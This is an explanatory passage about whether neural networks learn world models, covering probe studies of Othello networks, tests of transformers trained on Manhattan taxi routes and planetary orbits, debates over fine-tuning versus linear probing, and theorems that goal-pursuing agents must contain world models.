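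Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's internal values, and recovered the full board. They changed the internal values so that the probes read a different board, for example one with a single disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it uses this information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probes, which were non-linear, computed the board themselves.

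Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg answered this doubt later in 2023. They found that a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can recover the board state if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. Changing the model's internal values along the probe's directions again changed the predicted moves.

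Linear probes can also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three violations: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*). A simpler detector, which measures only how far the internal values shift from one move to the next, identified illegal moves better than chance.

This is good evidence that the network tracks a latent state, but weaker evidence of how. An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 concluded that the network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules, much like the language models that do arithmetic this way.

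### An inconsistent map of Manhattan

Legal outputs alone are weak evidence of a world model. In Connect Four, for example, every column is a legal move until it fills up, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make few illegal moves early in the game.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter consistency test to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed turns that exist. But they often failed the test, which requires routes that end at the same corner to allow the same onward journeys, and routes that end at different corners to allow different ones. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

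Such errors hardly mattered on ordinary journeys, but the directions became much less reliable when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. Networks trained on random walks through the city had more consistent maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random walks cover many more combinations of streets and turns. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models in a similar way, using adversarial move sequences to look for failures that typical games would not reveal.

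### Judging a model by how it extrapolates

Peter Chang and three of the Manhattan researchers developed an adaptation test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They call it an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the network's internal values. The idea, which comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, is that the way a model extrapolates from a few examples reveals which functions it tends to learn. If the model has learned a state, these should be functions of that state.

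Vafa and colleagues' simplest example is a walker who starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The sequences "right, left, right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. To test a network that has learned to predict legal steps, they give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for others. They then repeat this with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

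Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after the sequence $x$, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on the data set $D$. Respecting state means giving the same prediction to two inputs in the same state:

$$\text{R} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big).$$

Distinguishing state means giving different predictions to inputs in different states:

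$$\text{D} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

Both scores are averages over pairs of inputs and over the random data sets. They are only meaningful together, because a network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing, while random guesses distinguish states well but do not respect them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

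Planets have continuous states, so two orbits almost never share exactly the same state. The test therefore compares the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle makes similar predictions for two inputs across many small tasks, the network should too.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and wrote the positions of the planets and their sun as sequences of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

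This figure is easier to reach than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, measured against always predicting the average position on its orbit. But the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. When extrapolating, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

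They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Trained on 1% of the true force values from our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the sun's mass and $r$ the distance between them.

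| Sample | Formula that best described the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search method can work, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when it used predictions from an oracle that had the true state.

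Light and heavy planets follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun, so these orbits alone may not be enough to infer the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. The masses are constant within a system, so one known force and distance are enough to calculate all the other forces. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals their masses, and the result was again a wrong law.

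The experiment shows clearly that the transformer did not extrapolate by Newton's law. The conclusion that it applies a different law to each sample is less secure. All five samples came from a single fine-tuned network with fixed weights. If that network's predictions follow one complicated, inaccurate function, a search for short formulas could easily return a different result for each set of points.

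### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, using 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board. For comparison, they fine-tuned untrained networks of the same designs on the same small tasks. Besides the transformer, the table includes two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and Mamba, a newer design. All three update a compact summary of their input as they process it.

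| Network | Respects state: untrained | Respects state: pretrained | Distinguishes state: untrained | Distinguishes state: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |

The pretrained transformer respected state no better than the untrained one and distinguished states less well, although 99.9% of its top move predictions were legal. But the scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing states. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

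Pretraining helped much more when the new task was a natural function of the board. The transformer's accuracy at deciding which colour has more discs was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without. Its accuracy at deciding whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board was 96.5% with pretraining and 85.5% without. The difference may arise because the random labels are unrelated from one board to the next, whereas counting discs needs only the colour of each square. The low scores therefore do not show that pretraining taught the transformer nothing useful about the board.

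To find out what the networks prefer instead, Vafa and colleagues looked at different boards that allow the same next moves. On the line with five positions, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same steps. The pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. All the other networks showed a gap in the same direction. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The preference for grouping boards by legal moves is only partial, because a network that distinguished boards only by their legal moves would score 0 on boards that share them.

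Next-move training gives a network less reason to represent squares that do not affect the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it represents them at all. They separate the training signal for a feature at one point in a sequence into three parts:

- Direct learning, when the feature improves the very next prediction.
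- Pre-caching, when later predictions draw on the feature through attention, so it is worth storing in advance.
- Circuit sharing, when the same weights process every position in the sequence, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others.

In the Othello network that Rofin and colleagues trained, linear probes recovered the states of squares that mattered for the next move more accurately than those of squares that did not. The researchers then repeated the training run and measured how much each part of the training signal moved the network's internal values towards their final form. For squares that did not matter, direct learning had no clear effect (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) and pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) both had positive effects.

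This helps reconcile the probe evidence with the adaptation test. A network can represent most of the board because every square matters at some point in some game. It can still represent a square less reliably when that square does not affect the next move.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues blame much of the failure with orbits on how the first experiment presented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own arbitrary token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the published network's learned token representations with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. If all the bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 times the distance from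 the Earth to the Sun.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network cannot calculate gravity unless it represents distances accurately. But the transformer's precise predictions suggest that it had accurate positions in some form, and the researchers accept that it might have stored them non-linearly.

To see when a good map of positions forms, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With $D$ measuring the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins, the map's error followed

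$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helps, but it makes the positions less precise.

Using the coordinates as numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. With the best noise level, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted better than those that used tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, the networks that used coordinates could do worse on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had chosen tokens.

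The networks with continuous coordinates still did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened their context, the number of past positions they could use. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_i, \qquad a_i = -GM\,\frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third corrects for gravity. A network that sees only two past positions has to work out this correction to predict well. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it. Linear probes found the corresponding quantities inside the networks:

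| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore favour the one that represents ellipses. An ellipse is accurate for these data, since a single planet follows one, but it would fail if a second heavy planet disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but this is speculation.

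Their reply does not show that the force-based network would pass the test that the earlier transformer failed. They used probes to read forces from the network but did not fine-tune it on a small new task to see how it extrapolates. Their task was also simpler because the sun's mass and the strength of gravity were the same for every orbit. The force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, and the network never had to infer a mass.

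The choice of two past positions also relies on already knowing Newton's law, which needs only the current position and velocity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a system that reconstructs the orbit of Mars. The system found a stable, non-circular orbit consistent with Kepler's ellipse, but its design already included some of Kepler's assumptions.

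### Whether fine-tuning erases the physics

A different objection is that the adaptation test damages what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They used 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution to compare full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged.

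| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. Afterwards, the internal values corresponded less closely to a planet's speed and distance, while information about mass remained. Internò and colleagues link this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The uniform star mass cannot fully explain the original failure, because the 9,000 systems Vafa and colleagues used for their force formulas had stars of many different masses.

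The linear probe's success is also limited. Its average error of 24.5% is large for a law of physics. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted adds a $1/r^2$ term to a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the mass by $1/r^2$. The raw positions are also a weak baseline, because no weighted sum of coordinates can produce an inverse square. An untrained network of the same design would be a stricter control, because it also computes many non-linear functions of position.

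Fine-tuning a model before testing it can overstate what it had already learned, as well as understate it. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were poor at predicting simulated supernova explosions. Linear probes on the unchanged networks recovered little of the internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2, but after full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71. The networks had apparently learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

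The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a world model. If a network contains information about forces but loses it as soon as someone fine-tunes it, a probe of the original network will find that information, even though the network doesn't use it to learn the new task. The probe's result matters more to someone who wants to extract physics from the original network, while the adaptation test is closer to the intended use for someone who plans to fine-tune it for other problems. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same examples and include forms of fine-tuning that change fewer weights.

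### Large language models

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt they listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun, gave the forces at ten of them as unlabelled numbers, and asked for the rest. The answers were mostly poor.

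The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, and the arithmetic was easy. Multiplying any of the ten numbers by the squared distance gives a constant, from which the others can be calculated. A model trained on text that includes a law can therefore still fail to use it where it applies. But this test covered only five solar systems and provides little evidence about newer models.

In other tests, language models predict what an action will do in a text-based game. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that even strong models predict the complete next state with only modest accuracy when they rely on prompts alone. They have particular difficulty with arithmetic and with changes that the player's action does not cause. After fine-tuning, smaller open models get close to perfect scores in structured environments such as simulated households, but they score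 much lower in an open-ended shopping environment. These tests measure consistency, so high scores do not show how the models represent the state.

Combining methods can help test whether a predictor has recovered the states and laws behind its data. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses linear probes to look for the state inside language models that write plans, and separately checks whether the models give valid actions a higher probability than invalid ones. The models were trained only on plans with valid actions, so the second check goes beyond the training data.

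### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, anyone who can observe an agent's choices as it pursues enough different goals can reconstruct a world model of its environment. Here a world model means the transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

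The theorem concerns goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth $n$ is the largest number of steps it requires. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

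$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent must choose between the goal that the door opens at most $k$ times in ten attempts and the goal that it opens more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it is attempting. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on more than $k$ openings up to $k=6$ and on at most $k$ from $k=7$. An observer who sees the agent switch at seven out of ten estimates the probability as 0.7, without looking inside the agent.

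For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, goals of depth 51 guarantee an error below about 0.11. Reducing this to 0.01 requires a depth of roughly 5,600. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.007, several times the probability.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the depth requirement is essential, because an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. If it presses button A rather than button B to open a door, we can infer that A is at least as likely to work, but A's probability of opening it could still be anything from 0 to 1.

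The main theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state, chooses its actions without randomness and meets the success condition for every relevant goal. Real agents often fail completely at some goals, as did those that Richens and colleagues trained in an experiment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

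*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that an agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

These results are stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite to claim that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that the controller acts without randomness, which is also true of a controller that always takes the same action.

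The new theorem is about agents that pursue goals, so it does not settle the debate about the Othello and orbit networks, which only predict sequences. It shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses an internal model to plan, or where in the network such a model would be.

Succeeding at new goals also requires less knowledge than coping with new conditions. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one influences the other, but it needs to know this to predict the effect of intervening on one of them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that adapts to a sufficiently wide range of new conditions must have learned a causal model.
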